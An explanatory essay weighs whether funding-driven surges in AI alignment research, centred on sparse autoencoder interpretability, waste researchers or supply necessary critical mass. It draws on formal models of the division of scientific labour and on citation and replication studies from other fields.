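# Research surges after alignment funding programs: waste or necessary critical mass?

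## What the disagreement is about

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act in line with human aims and values. The field is small, and a few organisations steer much of its work through funding programs such as calls for proposals, prizes and fellowships, which offer money, mentoring or tools for named research directions. Applications to MATS, a program that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, grew roughly twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*. When a program or a well-known laboratory backs a direction, it can set off a research surge, a very rapid rise in the number of people and papers on that direction. Researchers disagree about whether surges waste scarce talent or are necessary in a young field.

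Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies what goes on inside language models, had put much of its effort into the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a tool that breaks a model's internal signals into parts that people can hope to read. According to an earlier progress update, the team's two main goals were scaling SAEs to larger models and doing more basic science on them. On 26 March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) announced in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* that the team was putting fundamental SAE research aside for the moment, after SAEs had done worse than a much simpler method at spotting harmful requests. They also speculated that interpretability researchers in general were "somewhat over invested in SAEs".

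That is a hedged claim, and people often repeat it without the hedges. Smith and colleagues kept SAEs as a tool and listed SAE problems they would still like to see someone solve. They did not call SAEs useless or ask everyone to stop working on them. Even so, a leading team had told its field that too many people were doing what the team itself had been doing. Critics of surges can point to the number of researchers who gathered around a disappointing tool, while defenders can reply that those researchers found out it was disappointing.

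### What a sparse autoencoder does, and what it has to beat

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a neural network's internal computations to explain its behaviour. Studying single neurons mostly does not work, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction that runs across many neurons. If this hypothesis is correct, researchers have to find those directions.

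SAEs are an attempt to find them without telling the computer what to look for. Let h be an activation, the list of d numbers that a model computes at one layer for one token (a word or part of a word). The SAE converts h into a sparse code z, a much longer list of m numbers, most of them zero. To get z it multiplies h by a matrix of learned weights, adds a constant to each entry and, in the basic version, sets every negative result to zero. It then computes a reconstruction of h, written b + Dz, where b is a fixed offset and the m columns of D are directions in the space of activations. Each of these learned directions is a latent, and its entry in z gives the strength with which it is active. Training adjusts all the weights so as to make the following loss small over a very large number of activations:

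L = ‖h − (b + Dz)‖² + α‖z‖₁

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activation and the rebuilt one. The right-hand term is the sparsity penalty, the sum of the absolute values in z times α, a constant the researcher chooses. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu et al., 2025) explains that a large α gives sparser codes but loses information about h, while a small α keeps the information but makes the codes somewhat harder to read.

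For example, suppose activations had only two numbers, b were zero, and D held three latents: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (1.2, 1.6) could then be written as 1.2 times (1, 0) plus 1.6 times (0, 1), or as 2 times (0.6, 0.8). Both codes reconstruct it exactly, but the penalty is 2.8α for the first and 2α for the second, so training favours the single latent. Researchers hope that in a real model such a latent matches one concept.

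This is only a hope, because nothing in the loss refers to concepts. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) is a review that the non-profit Apollo Research compiled for the funder Schmidt Sciences. It described SAEs and their close relatives as the field's most popular way of taking a network apart without labelled data, but warned that sparsity is a poor proxy for interpretability. This matters for the argument about surges because the loss gives every newcomer two numbers to improve, and a paper that improves them looks like progress whether or not anyone can do more with the resulting SAE.

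Researchers are therefore interested in downstream tasks, meaning tasks that can be stated without mentioning the technique under test, such as detecting harmful requests. On such a task, the SAE is compared with a baseline, the simpler method that a new technique must beat to be worth using. The natural baseline here is the linear probe. To build one, a researcher collects activations from harmful and harmless requests, labels them, and fits a weight for each entry of the activation so that the weighted sum is high for the harmful ones. A probe detects one property, chosen beforehand, and needs labels, whereas an SAE needs none and might reveal properties nobody thought to look for. A negative result is a finding that a technique does not do what people hoped, or does it no better than the baseline.

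Some researchers object to judging interpretability methods by whether they improve metrics. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a method can reveal real structure inside a model without beating a simple baseline, and that a field which counts only improved metrics will end up with whatever research improves them. Anyone who accepts this will consider fewer SAE papers wasted than someone who judges the papers by whether they help catch harmful requests.

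### The case against surges and the case for them

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and a co-author made the accusation of waste in the commentary *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They list interpretability methods that caused excitement and then disappointed, and warn against overinvesting in unpromising ideas at the expense of better ones. In their view, attention should follow a method's track record much more than the enthusiasm of Anthropic's leadership and grantmakers.

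The argument holds even if the favoured direction is a good one. Newcomers all follow the same few signals, going where the mentors, tools and grants are. Each then looks for a project small enough to finish, which tends to be a slight variation on the last paper. The hundredth such variation adds little even in an excellent direction, while some other direction has nobody working on it. Much of this work would be redundant, meaning that the field would have learned the same things at the same time without it. Transformer reports a related complaint from researchers in natural language processing, the older academic field that studies language software. They say that new arrivals in mechanistic interpretability do not engage with the mainstream literature and so reinvent existing methods.

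Some figures support the claim that newcomers concentrate on the same topics. Charbel-Raphaël (2023), in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, attacked interpretability research well before the DeepMind decision. By Charbel-Raphaël's count, 14 of the 16 final projects in the June 2023 round of ARENA, a training course in AI safety, were on interpretability, and interpretability hackathons run by the organisation Apart Research drew 3.12 times as many participants as its other hackathons. These figures cover beginners on short projects, so they show what attracted newcomers but not whether the projects duplicated one another. Someone who had run the most recent round of ARENA replied that the final projects are mainly meant to teach engineering and teamwork, not to turn people into safety researchers.

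*The Field of AI Alignment*, a post from the same critical school, goes further and claims that most safety researchers work on problems that are easy to study rather than the ones that need solving.

On the other side, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that "we need many more" independent and academic interpretability researchers. In the essay, published in April 2025, a few weeks after the DeepMind announcement, he argued that the work has a better chance if it spans the whole scientific community. The underlying idea is critical mass, the number of researchers below which a direction yields little and above which results start to build on one another. Two hundred people with shared models, code and vocabulary can compare findings more easily than ten people with ten private tools, and a few of them will have the time and motive to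 check what the others claim.

The checking may be the stronger half of this defence. One failed experiment with a new tool is very weak evidence against it, because the tool may be badly trained or the task badly chosen. Smith and colleagues said their own disheartening result would not have been enough to make them change course without similar failures in parallel projects. A team working alone might have kept tuning its SAEs for years. So a surge can be worthwhile even when the research direction turns out to be disappointing, provided that this becomes clear quickly and publicly.

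Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, objected to Charbel-Raphaël on different grounds. He argued that nobody can list the uses of a breakthrough before it happens, so demanding a worked-out path to impact is the wrong test for novel science. But he granted, based on the ARENA and hackathon numbers, that people were probably giving interpretability too much weight. Charbel-Raphaël later wrote that the agenda looked more feasible than he had thought, mainly because of SAEs and a second family of techniques that act on a model's internal representations. He did not change his view of what the field's priorities should be, though.

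The two most vocal participants both have a stake in the debate. The AI Frontiers commentary recommends representation engineering, an approach that Hendrycks helped to develop. Amodei's company hires interpretability researchers, invests in interpretability start-ups and hopes to gain commercially from the work. Either could still be right, but their interests are a reason to want evidence from other sources.

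### Why two similar papers may or may not be waste

Reading the papers is usually not enough to tell whether research is redundant. For example, two groups might each train an SAE on the same public language model in the same spring, and each report a latent that activates on insults.

If the later group used the same texts and measurements, and nobody had doubted the earlier result, then the later paper is redundant and the group could have spent the spring on something else. But if the earlier result rested on one small collection of texts, and the later group repeated the study on another to see whether the result held, then the later paper is a replication. Replication duplicates effort but adds evidence, and it adds the most when the earlier result doesn't hold.

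Alternatively, the groups may have been racing to publish first, each knowing or suspecting that someone else was close. In that case, the losing paper added nothing to what the field knew, but without the losing group the winners might have waited until autumn. The rivalry may therefore have brought the result forward by a few months. It may equally have led both groups to skip the baseline. The abstracts would look much the same in all these cases.

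Real examples are just as hard to classify. Amodei writes that Anthropic discovered the use of SAEs for separating concepts "in parallel with others", which is consistent with either independent discovery or a race. The negative results of early 2025 look more like checks. A month before the DeepMind announcement, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) had also compared SAEs with simpler methods in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. In their informal account of the project, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they report that SAEs repeatedly looked promising until they tried hard to find a strong baseline, and then the advantage disappeared.

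The second of these two similar papers made the first more believable, but Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda co-wrote both, so the second test is less independent than it looks from the titles. The Kantamneni study also came out of Nanda's stream at MATS, the kind of fellowship that critics blame for crowding, yet it is one of the more useful pieces of evidence against the crowd's favourite tool.

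### What the evidence has to settle

Much of the quarrel comes down to three questions that people tend to argue about as if they were one.

If critical mass is real, each additional researcher in a direction is worth more than the last up to some point and less after it. Critics and defenders may be describing opposite sides of that point, but neither the AI Frontiers commentary nor Amodei's essay gives a number for how many researchers a direction needs. Amodei wanted more researchers in interpretability as a whole, while Smith and colleagues thought there was too much investment in one technique within it, so both could be right.

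The disagreement is partly about how varied the work is. A count of papers can't distinguish a hundred people adjusting the same two terms of the same loss from a hundred people trying to break the method in different ways. Smith and colleagues wanted future SAE research to spend much less effort on the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, and more on the limits that make SAEs less useful in practice. In February 2025, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* still noted "surprisingly few negative results" for SAEs on downstream tasks. This is a problem for the defence of research surges, which relies on many researchers finding failures.

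The opportunity cost of a surge is what the same people and money would have produced elsewhere, and it is the hardest of these things to observe. Charbel-Raphaël thought it could be huge, especially for researchers at the big laboratories, who have other good options. It may be smaller for beginners. One reply to his post held that interpretability is almost the only thing junior researchers can productively work on, and a comment on a separate post, *A Rocket Interpretability Analogy*, attributes the field's popularity to well-scoped projects and quick feedback, which most other alignment directions lack. If so, a beginner moved out of SAE research might have produced nothing.

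The problem with this defence is that a research direction has well-scoped projects only after earlier researchers have built the tools and found the tractable problems. A direction that has never had enough people working on it at one time will lack both. Its poor prospects may then be partly a result of the surge into a neighbouring direction, and the field may give up a lot even if each newcomer who joins the surge gives up little.

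## Models of how researchers should divide their effort

Several philosophers and economists have built small mathematical models of research communities, which offer one way to reason about an opportunity cost that nobody can observe. They use the models to study how researchers should divide themselves among rival approaches, and how they will divide themselves if each is seeking credit. The models are crude, and their creators did not have AI in mind. But the assumptions are explicit, so a reader can change one and see whether the conclusion still holds.

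### A hundred researchers and two agendas

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, tells a fable about chemists who all want to know the structure of one very important molecule. They can study it with X-rays, or they can guess and build toy models. Everyone agrees that a chemist has a better chance with X-rays, and since they are all rational, they all use X-rays. But only guesswork can reveal this molecule's structure, so the community never finds it, even though each chemist made a sensible choice.

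To make this precise, Kitcher gives every method a returns curve P(n), the chance that it delivers the answer when n people work on it. The curve starts at zero, rises with n and levels off at a ceiling p, the method's chance of success if labour were unlimited. The workforce has a constant size N, people recognise a correct answer when they see one, and at most one of the two methods can work, so their chances simply add up. In his simplest case

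P(n) = p(1 − e^(−kn))

where a larger k means that the method responds faster to extra people.

Suppose 100 researchers choose between agenda A, with p = 0.6, and agenda B, with p = 0.3, and k is 1/20 for both. Returns then diminish from the start, with each newcomer adding about 5 percent less than the one before. The first person on A adds 0.029 to the expected number of successes, while the hundredth adds 0.0002.

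The total is highest when one more person would add the same amount on either agenda. In Kitcher's formula, this happens when the number of people on A is n = (kN + ln p_A − ln p_B)/2k, which here is (5 + 0.69)/0.1, or about 57. With 57 people on A and 43 on B, the total is 0.83, compared with 0.60 if everybody works on A. Although A is twice as promising, it gets only 14 more people than B because the first 57 already bring it to 94 percent of its maximum.

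Kitcher then replaces his high-minded chemists with egoists who want a prize. If a method succeeds, everyone who used it has an equal chance of winning, so each person's expected share is P(n)/n. People switch methods until nobody can gain by it, which in the example happens at 72 on A and 28 on B, for a total of 0.81. Kitcher's rule of thumb, that egoists split in proportion to the ceilings, would give 67 to 33, but it is accurate only for larger k. Somewhat too many people choose A because a newcomer's expected share comes mostly from colleagues' shares. The 73rd person on A would collect a share of 0.008 but add only 0.0008 to the total, and would add more than four times as much on B.

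The loss here is 0.02 with moderate crowding and 0.23 with total crowding. Anyone who accepts this curve can agree with the critics that too many people work on a popular direction, but still think the loss is small unless almost nobody works on the alternative.

Even the 0.23 depends on the assumption that A and B cannot both work. Kitcher admits that this assumption is substantial, though he says that dropping it leads to qualitatively similar conclusions. If the two agendas instead succeed or fail independently, and a second success adds nothing, the chance of at least one success is 0.68 for both the 57 to 43 split and the 72 to 28 split, and 0.60 if everyone works on A. Total crowding is still the worst choice, but it now lowers that chance by about 0.08.

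Kitcher also considers rival theories, one of which is true. Let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities of the stronger and the weaker theory. If everyone commits to the stronger theory, the community gains u₁ if it is true and loses u₁ if it is false. If the community divides and pursues both theories adequately, it has some chance p of settling the matter, which is worth a smaller u₂. Dividing is better when pu₂ > (q₁ − q₂)u₁. With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and an even chance of settling the matter, dividing is better if u₂ is more than 40 percent of u₁. People who think there is very little time left may reasonably value a later answer at less than that, in which case they should prefer a surge.

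One objection to these models is that researchers do not know the probabilities. Kitcher replies that they have a rough sense of when a method has too many people working on it, or too few to make progress, and that exact numbers merely idealise such judgments. Jamie Shaw, a philosopher of science, disagrees. He argues that the models of Kitcher and later writers rest on an unstated and problematic assumption that we can predict the content of future research, and he proposes allocating funding by lottery instead.

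Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon, who also criticised Kitcher's model, proposed an alternative. The University of Pennsylvania's *Division of Cognitive Labor* describes it as a model in which research approaches are points on a landscape, and scientists learn the value of each point only by exploring. Weisberg (2013), in *Modeling herding behavior and its risks*, found that herding was surprisingly robust in models of communities whose members are reluctant to take research risks. Rewarding risk helped slightly. This is less encouraging than Kitcher's model, in which self-interested scientists spread out on their own as soon as they see that an approach is crowded.

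### Credit only for the first

Kitcher's egoists all compete for one prize. The priority rule creates a similar competition in real science by giving credit to the first to make a discovery and little or none to everyone else. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, defends the rule as a way to allocate researchers among research programs. His argument applies to races in which any success after the first brings little extra benefit to society.

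Romero (2017), in *Novelty vs. Replicability*, explains the mechanism by comparing two reward systems. If every program earned credit according to its expected usefulness, researchers would spread out, but too many would join weak programs that are likely to come second. When only the winner gets credit, the chance of finishing first matters more, and researchers shift towards the stronger program. Strevens concludes that the resulting split roughly maximises the benefit to society.

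This shift is an improvement only if the stronger program would otherwise be short of people. In the version of the example where A and B can both succeed independently, the best split is 63 to 37. If each success earns credit whenever it comes, with equal shares for everyone on the agenda, the researchers settle at 72 to 28. If only the first success counts, and a coin toss decides who was first when both succeed, they settle at 80 to 20, and the chance of at least one success falls slightly, from 0.68 to 0.67. This differs from Strevens's result largely because of how the winners share the credit. In his model they earn it in proportion to what they contributed, whereas equal shares give too much credit to people who join late.

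Strevens returned to the problem in *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013). He writes that, if all goes well, the priority rule deprives fashionable ideas of resources when too many people already work on them. The paper examines how the rule might fail to do this.

Romero's own objection is that the winner may not have contributed anything. The defence of the priority rule assumes that the first report of a finding is correct, so a second team adds nothing by finding it again. But referees do not rerun experiments, and journals award priority before anyone knows whether the result holds. Romero cites an attempt to replicate published psychology findings, in which only about 39 percent held up, and another at the biotechnology firm Amgen, where scientists could reproduce 11 percent of 53 landmark papers in preclinical cancer research. The papers that failed had been cited about as often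 as the ones that held up. If first reports are this unreliable, the second paper on a topic can be worth more than the first, and a model that gives it no value will exaggerate the waste in a surge. The same argument also weakens the defence of surges, because a system that rewards only novelty gives researchers in a crowded field little reason to do the checking that is supposed to justify the crowd.

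Racing may also lower the quality of the first report. ASU News' *How evolution can change science for the better* (2021) describes a computer model in which scientists competing for priority investigate or abandon questions. The model was motivated by the worry that people are tempted to cut corners when everyone works hard but only the first succeeds. The publishers PLOS and eLife had already introduced "scoop protection", which lets researchers publish a finding identical to one that has recently appeared. According to the article, nobody had a good idea whether such reforms make sense.

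### Why rivals pick similar projects

A headcount cannot show how much the work of the 72 people on agenda A overlaps. *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 1987) models this kind of overlap with two rival teams that each pick a project. Society benefits only from the better of the two results, and the team that produces it takes the whole reward. The projects lie along a line. Two that are close together tend to succeed or fail together, and a project costs more the further it is from the middle, because unusual research needs unusual materials. Dasgupta and Maskin prove that under these conditions the teams choose projects that are more alike than is best for society.

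Suppose two teams each have a 40 percent chance of success, and a coin toss decides who gets the prize if both succeed. If their projects are so similar that they always succeed or fail together, society has a 40 percent chance of getting the result, and each team has a 20 percent chance of the prize. Now one team moves to an unrelated project with the same 40 percent chance of success. Society's chance rises by 24 points to 64 percent, but the moving team's chance of the prize rises by only 12 points, to 32 percent. The other 12 points go to its rival, which now sometimes succeeds when the moving team fails. If moving is as bad for the team as losing 15 points, it will stay where it is, although society would have been 9 points better off if it had moved.

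This result is probably the best formal support for the critics, since the team that stays in the crowded area is neither lazy nor mistaken about its incentives. It also fits the critics' complaint that newcomers write slight variations on the last paper, to the extent that leaving the area means giving up its tools and mentors.

Even so, Dasgupta and Maskin argue that "parallelism need not imply waste", because research is uncertain and society usually benefits from having several projects on the same problem. The exception is when returns to scale increase enough to outweigh the benefits of diversification, in which case society should put everything into a single project. In a footnote they exclude independent confirmation of a discovery as "a different matter altogether", so their result does not count against replication. Nor does finding that two groups made the same discovery prove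 that the groups were too similar. An ideal allocation would also produce some such coincidences, so the test is whether there are too many on average. They tentatively conclude that there are, but they hold the number of teams constant and describe the bias as local, so it need not show what the best overall arrangement looks like.

Another result in the same paper fits the critics' story less well. In a large class of cases, competition leads teams to take too much risk, because a team that needs to come first gains from a project with a wider spread of outcomes. Critics who complain that surges produce safe, minor papers can use the result on similarity, but they need another explanation for why the papers are safe.

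Models with other assumptions give different results. Bhattacharya and Mookherjee (1986), in *Portfolio Choice in Research and Development*, found that neither firms nor society prefer correlated projects as such. This is compatible with the calculation above, in which a team would move if moving had no disadvantage. The bias appears when choosing a different project costs money or lowers the chance of success. Letina (2016), in *The road not taken*, found that more intense competition between firms increases the variety of projects and reduces duplication, which is nearly the opposite of what Dasgupta and Maskin's work would suggest. In Letina's model, a merger also reduces duplication, but it reduces variety too. Putting a few organisations in charge of a field could therefore eliminate redundant papers but also reduce the number of different approaches tried.

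### When unfair credit helps

Funders and prize committees can change how much credit a success brings. *Mechanisms for (mis)allocating scientific credit* (Kleinberg and Oren, 2011) shows that allocating credit fairly, in proportion to a project's importance and equally among those who succeed at it, generally leads self-interested researchers to choose a worse set of projects than they could. It also shows that two things people often complain about in science, too much credit for some questions and too much for some researchers, can each make the community more productive in its model. The second is a version of the Matthew effect, in which people who are already famous get more credit than their contribution deserves.

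In the example of the 100 researchers, fair credit led to a split of 72 to 28, with too many on A. If the community exaggerates a success on B by a factor of about 1.6, they settle at the best split, 57 to 43. Giving some researchers more credit than they deserve can have a similar effect. If a few famous people on A take most of its credit, their less famous colleagues have a reason to try B.

But exaggeration can just as easily lower the total. If the community overvalues success on A by a factor of about 2.5, nobody has a reason to work on B, and the total drops to 0.60. Using credit to correct crowding requires knowing which agenda should get the bonus and roughly how large it should be, so Shaw's objection that we cannot foresee what research will find is at least as damaging to this scheme as to Kitcher's model. Kleinberg and Oren show that a suitable unequal allocation of credit exists.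 A prominent laboratory that lends its prestige to one direction also distributes credit unequally, but it would be a coincidence if it did so in the amounts the model requires.

### When everyone hears the same news

In the models so far, researchers know how good the agendas are. Kevin Zollman dropped this assumption in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) and *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010). His simulated scientists have to find out which of two methods works better. In each round, every scientist uses the method that currently looks better to them, observes the result, hears the results of the colleagues they are in contact with, and revises their beliefs by the rules of probability. Communities in which everyone hears every result settle on a method faster than communities with fewer connections, but they settle on the worse method more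 often.

Evidence about a method comes only from people who use it, so if everyone gives up a better method, nobody discovers the mistake. Suppose the old method works half the time and a new one works 60 percent of the time. Two groups each try the new method ten times and give it up if it succeeds in fewer than half of the trials. If they pool their 20 trials, there is about a 1 in 8 chance that both give it up. If they judge separately, each group has about a 1 in 6 chance of giving it up, but the chance that both do is only about 1 in 36. Otherwise, at least one group continues and can later convince the other.

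Zollman's 2010 paper adds that strong initial opinions can have the same benefit as poor communication. Researchers who hold them keep using an unpopular method long enough to test it fairly, even when everyone hears all the results. But if researchers have strong opinions and also communicate poorly, the disagreement can last far too long. *Diversity and the division of cognitive labor*, a review covering Zollman, Kitcher and Strevens, attributes many of the benefits of dividing research to such differences between researchers.

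The main published objection comes from *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Sarah Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor, 2017), which varied the settings of Zollman's model and found that limiting communication helps only in a narrow range of them, roughly when the problem is hard. The disadvantage of full communication mostly disappears with larger samples, more researchers or a bigger difference between the methods. It is hard to say whether interpretability research falls in that narrow range. Its experiments are cheap and numerous, which suggests that communication does little harm, but differences between methods can be small and depend on the task.

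Zollman's result points to a drawback of the shared models and vocabulary that defenders of surges value. Researchers who can easily compare findings also learn of discouraging results at about the same time. This rapid spread of information can lead a field to abandon a direction too early, just as it can lead the field to enter one too quickly.

### If a direction needs a minimum number of people

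The case for critical mass starts from a different returns curve. In this version of the original example, each agenda yields nothing with fewer than 60 researchers and its full 0.6 or 0.3 with 60 or more. The 57–43 split that was best before now yields nothing, while a 72–28 split yields 0.6, as does putting all 100 researchers on A. Concentrating researchers on A is now better than dividing them more evenly, even though the agendas are as promising as before and the number of researchers is the same.

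A sudden jump at 60 is an extreme case. Kitcher doubted that returns are always steepest at the beginning, and suggested a smoother curve on which they rise slowly at first, then quickly "once a critical mass of workers has accumulated", and finally level off. If a method reaches its ceiling at M people, and s is n/M, this curve is P(n) = p(3s² − 2s³) up to M and p after that. The table gives the total for three ways of dividing the 100 researchers under several curves.

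| Returns to each agenda | 57 on A, 43 on B | 72 on A, 28 on B | 100 on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diminishing from the start | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| Smooth critical mass, ceiling reached at 60 people | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| Smooth critical mass, ceiling reached at 100 people | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Nothing below 40 people, everything from 40 on | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Nothing below 60 people, everything from 60 on | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

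So defenders need to show more than that critical mass exists. A threshold of 40 favours the even split even more strongly than diminishing returns do, because both agendas can then have the researchers they need. Concentration is better only when the threshold is so large that the field cannot staff two directions. That is conceivable in a field as small as alignment, but harder to argue for a single technique such as the SAE, on which a handful of people can produce results.

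Defenders of critical mass less often mention that it also makes crowds harder to break up. In the second row of the table, the best division gives a total of 0.84. If researchers chase credit that is shared equally, and at least ten of them start on A, they all end up on A, for a total of 0.60. Anyone who moves to B alone gets almost no credit, because B has no critical mass. Even if 45 people moved together, each would get slightly less credit than by staying. With everyone on A, the total is 0.24 below the best result, whereas under diminishing returns the credit seekers came within 0.02 of it.

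Kitcher saw this problem and concluded that some local autocracy makes science more flexible. One researcher who switches cannot make the neglected method worth joining, but a laboratory director who moves the whole staff sometimes can. If each agenda needed only 30 people to reach its ceiling, eight researchers who left A together would each be better off on B. Others would follow until the community settled at about 67 to 33, and the total would rise from 0.60 to 0.90. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, likewise argues that a good division of labour depends on institutions as well as an invisible hand.

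A funding program is such an institution. A fellowship that places eight people on a neglected direction in the same summer does what Kitcher's laboratory director does. With a threshold of 60 and a split of 57 to 43, no researcher can improve anything by moving alone, but a funder who moves three people from B to A raises the total from 0 to 0.6. In these cases the surge is the purpose of the program, not herding. The same funder could also move everyone to B, where they would stay, and the total would be 0.3.

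The models leave open whether real research looks like the first row of the table or the last. Kitcher offers both kinds of curve as possibilities, while Dasgupta and Maskin mention increasing returns only in parentheses. Owen Cotton-Barratt, in a post for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, calls it a mainstream, though not universally accepted, view that returns to research diminish as people use up the easy gains. He argues that returns are approximately logarithmic, so each doubling of effort adds about the same amount. If that holds for both agendas, with A's returns twice B's, the best split is 67 to 33, close to the credit seekers' split in the original example. In a companion post, Cotton-Barratt makes returns depend on how difficulty is distributed across problems and on whether people tackle the most worthwhile problems first or the easiest. That describes a field with a supply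 of separate problems, and it would not hold for one where most problems can't be solved until somebody has built the tools.

The required group size therefore has to be measured, and publication records offer some evidence on it. But even the curve most favorable to surges justifies them only up to a point. With a threshold of 60, the first 59 people on agenda A look like waste until the sixtieth arrives. All 60 then turn out to have been necessary, but the other 40 add nothing by joining them.

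## What publication and funding records show about crowded fields

Evidence on real crowding comes from papers, citations, grant applications and shared databases, because nobody assigns scientists to fields at random. Most of the large studies cover biology, medicine and physics, where these records are long and detailed. These studies can test some of the models' assumptions about credit, copying and thresholds, but in nearly all of them something other than crowding could explain part of the pattern.

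### Fields that publish more than anyone can read

Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, analysed 90 million papers from 1960 to 2014 and the 1.8 billion citations among them. For each of the 241 subjects in the Web of Science, a citation database, they compared years with few papers to years with many. They expected that readers in large fields who can't keep up would rely on work they already know, leading authors to tie their papers to famous ones to get noticed. They also expected new ideas to arrive so fast that they compete for attention and none spreads through the whole field.

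The citation data fit both expectations. When electrical engineering produced about 10,000 papers a year, the most-cited 1 percent received 8.6 percent of the citations. At 100,000 papers a year, they received 16.7 percent, while the share of the less-cited half fell from 43.7 percent to just over 20 percent. The ranking of the most-cited papers also changes less from year to year in large fields. The correlation between one year's ranking of the top 50 and the next year's is about 0.25 in a field with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in a field with 100,000.

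To see whether new papers replace old ideas or build on them, Chu and Evans used a disruption score. Suppose that i later papers cite a given paper but none of its references, j cite both the paper and some of its references, and k cite only the references. The score is then

D = (i − j)/(i + j + k)

A paper's disruption score is positive if most later papers that cite it do not also cite the earlier work it cites. About 49 percent of papers have a positive score when a field publishes 1,000 papers a year, compared with 27 percent at 10,000 and 13 percent at 100,000.

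Fields usually grow as they get older, so age might explain all of this. Chu and Evans's *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* tries to separate the effects of size and age. Within a subject, and controlling for calendar year, a tenfold increase in papers raises the correlation for the top 50 by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of ageing. Growth from 1,000 to 100,000 papers would therefore raise it by 0.18, compared with a raw difference of 0.49. Size still matters, but its effect is probably much smaller than the raw difference. Chu and Evans also followed individual authors in electrical engineering. The same author was about 2 percentage points more likely to cite a paper from the top 0.1 percent when the field was ten times as large, so the pattern isn't just due to newcomers with different habits.

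Those checks don't cover the disruption scores, where changes over time are a bigger worry. Alexander Petersen, Felber Arroyave and Fabio Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation*, point out that reference lists have grown longer over the decades. The more references a paper has, the more likely it is that later papers citing it also cite one of those references, which lowers D even if the science hasn't changed.

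A field can progress even when its most-cited papers stay the same. The most-cited paper in molecular biology dates from 1976 and has ranked first every year since 1982, yet Chu and Evans concede that the field could hardly be called stagnant. Some people in large fields do share their concern. In *Analyzing some concepts of immune regulation of the last three decades*, an immunologist with more than fifty years' experience responded to their paper by describing unease at how information overload had changed the field's culture, though this is only one person's impression of one field.

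Chu and Evans may be right, but they measured how much a field publishes, and critics of surges object to how a field divides its effort. If fifty researchers leave SAEs for a neglected alignment topic, the AI field still publishes as many papers and its readers are just as overloaded. Chu and Evans studied only fields and large subfields because they had no way to sort papers more finely. Their study is better evidence against rewarding people for the number of papers they write than against sending many people in one direction. The mechanism they propose would fit a surge, since a tired reviewer can easily place a slight variation on a famous method, but they didn't test it at that scale.

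### Repeated experiments and unchecked claims

*Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery* (Rzhetsky, Foster and colleagues, 2015) comes closer to the question of redundant work. The researchers modelled biomedical knowledge as a network of molecules, and research as a sequence of experiments that uncovers the links between them. A research strategy is efficient if it uncovers the important links with few experiments. In millions of articles from 30 years, they found that scientists mostly explore the neighbourhood of central, already important molecules. They concluded that this probably helps careers but slows discovery, especially in mature fields.

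UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* (2015) describes how the university's researchers tested thousands of strategies on a supercomputer. In the more efficient strategies, experiments became riskier over time and tested more distant connections, whereas scientists in real fields became more cautious as their fields aged. Publishing more failed experiments would also speed up discovery if scientists took more risks.

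Rzhetsky said that spending large resources on a small part of the network works in new fields, where many experiments have a good chance of revealing something, but becomes wasteful in established ones. This distinction helps the defenders of surges, because SAE research was new in 2023. On this view, the mistake would be for a field to stay crowded too long, and critics would have to show that the easy findings had run out well before researchers left.

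A companion study, which UChicago Medicine describes in the same article, found that scientists were six times more likely to do "repeat" research than to report a new link between chemicals. The ratio stayed stable for 25 years even though the number of possible new links grew rapidly. Repeat research here includes any study of a known link, so measuring waste would require separating redundant work from replication.

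In *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019) collected 51,292 published claims that a certain drug raises or lowers the activity of a certain gene. They looked up each drug-gene pair in a large set of automated experiments, in which robots had exposed human cells to thousands of substances, and counted a claim as replicated if the effect went in the claimed direction. A random guess would be right about half the time.

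Only one supporting paper turned up for 89 percent of the claims. So biomedical scientists seem to study the same molecules repeatedly but rarely confirm the same specific claim about them. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different data and units, but it suggests that researchers can keep publishing on the same topics without doing much of the checking that defenders of surges count on.

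Claims supported by several papers were more reliable. Among effects that held across experimental conditions, claims with a single paper or evenly disputed evidence replicated 19 percent more often than chance, or about 60 percent of the time. Claims with the strongest support, from about seven papers on average, replicated 45.5 percent more often than chance, or roughly 73 percent of the time, although the uncertainty is large (the 95 percent interval runs from 21.8 to 74.2 percent above chance). Part of this difference is due to selection, because the first papers on claims that later gained strong support were already right 72 percent of the time. The later papers were still useful, mainly because they separated the trustworthy claims from the rest, which nobody could have done beforehand.

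### When many papers come from few people

For 2,493 claims supported by more than one paper, Danchev and colleagues also measured how unequally the authors shared the work. A community is centralised if a few people contribute to most of the papers on a claim, and decentralised if everyone contributes to the same number. The odds that a claim replicated were almost two thirds lower in the most centralised communities than in the least centralised. A claim with many papers from a centralised community was about as likely to replicate as a claim with only one paper.

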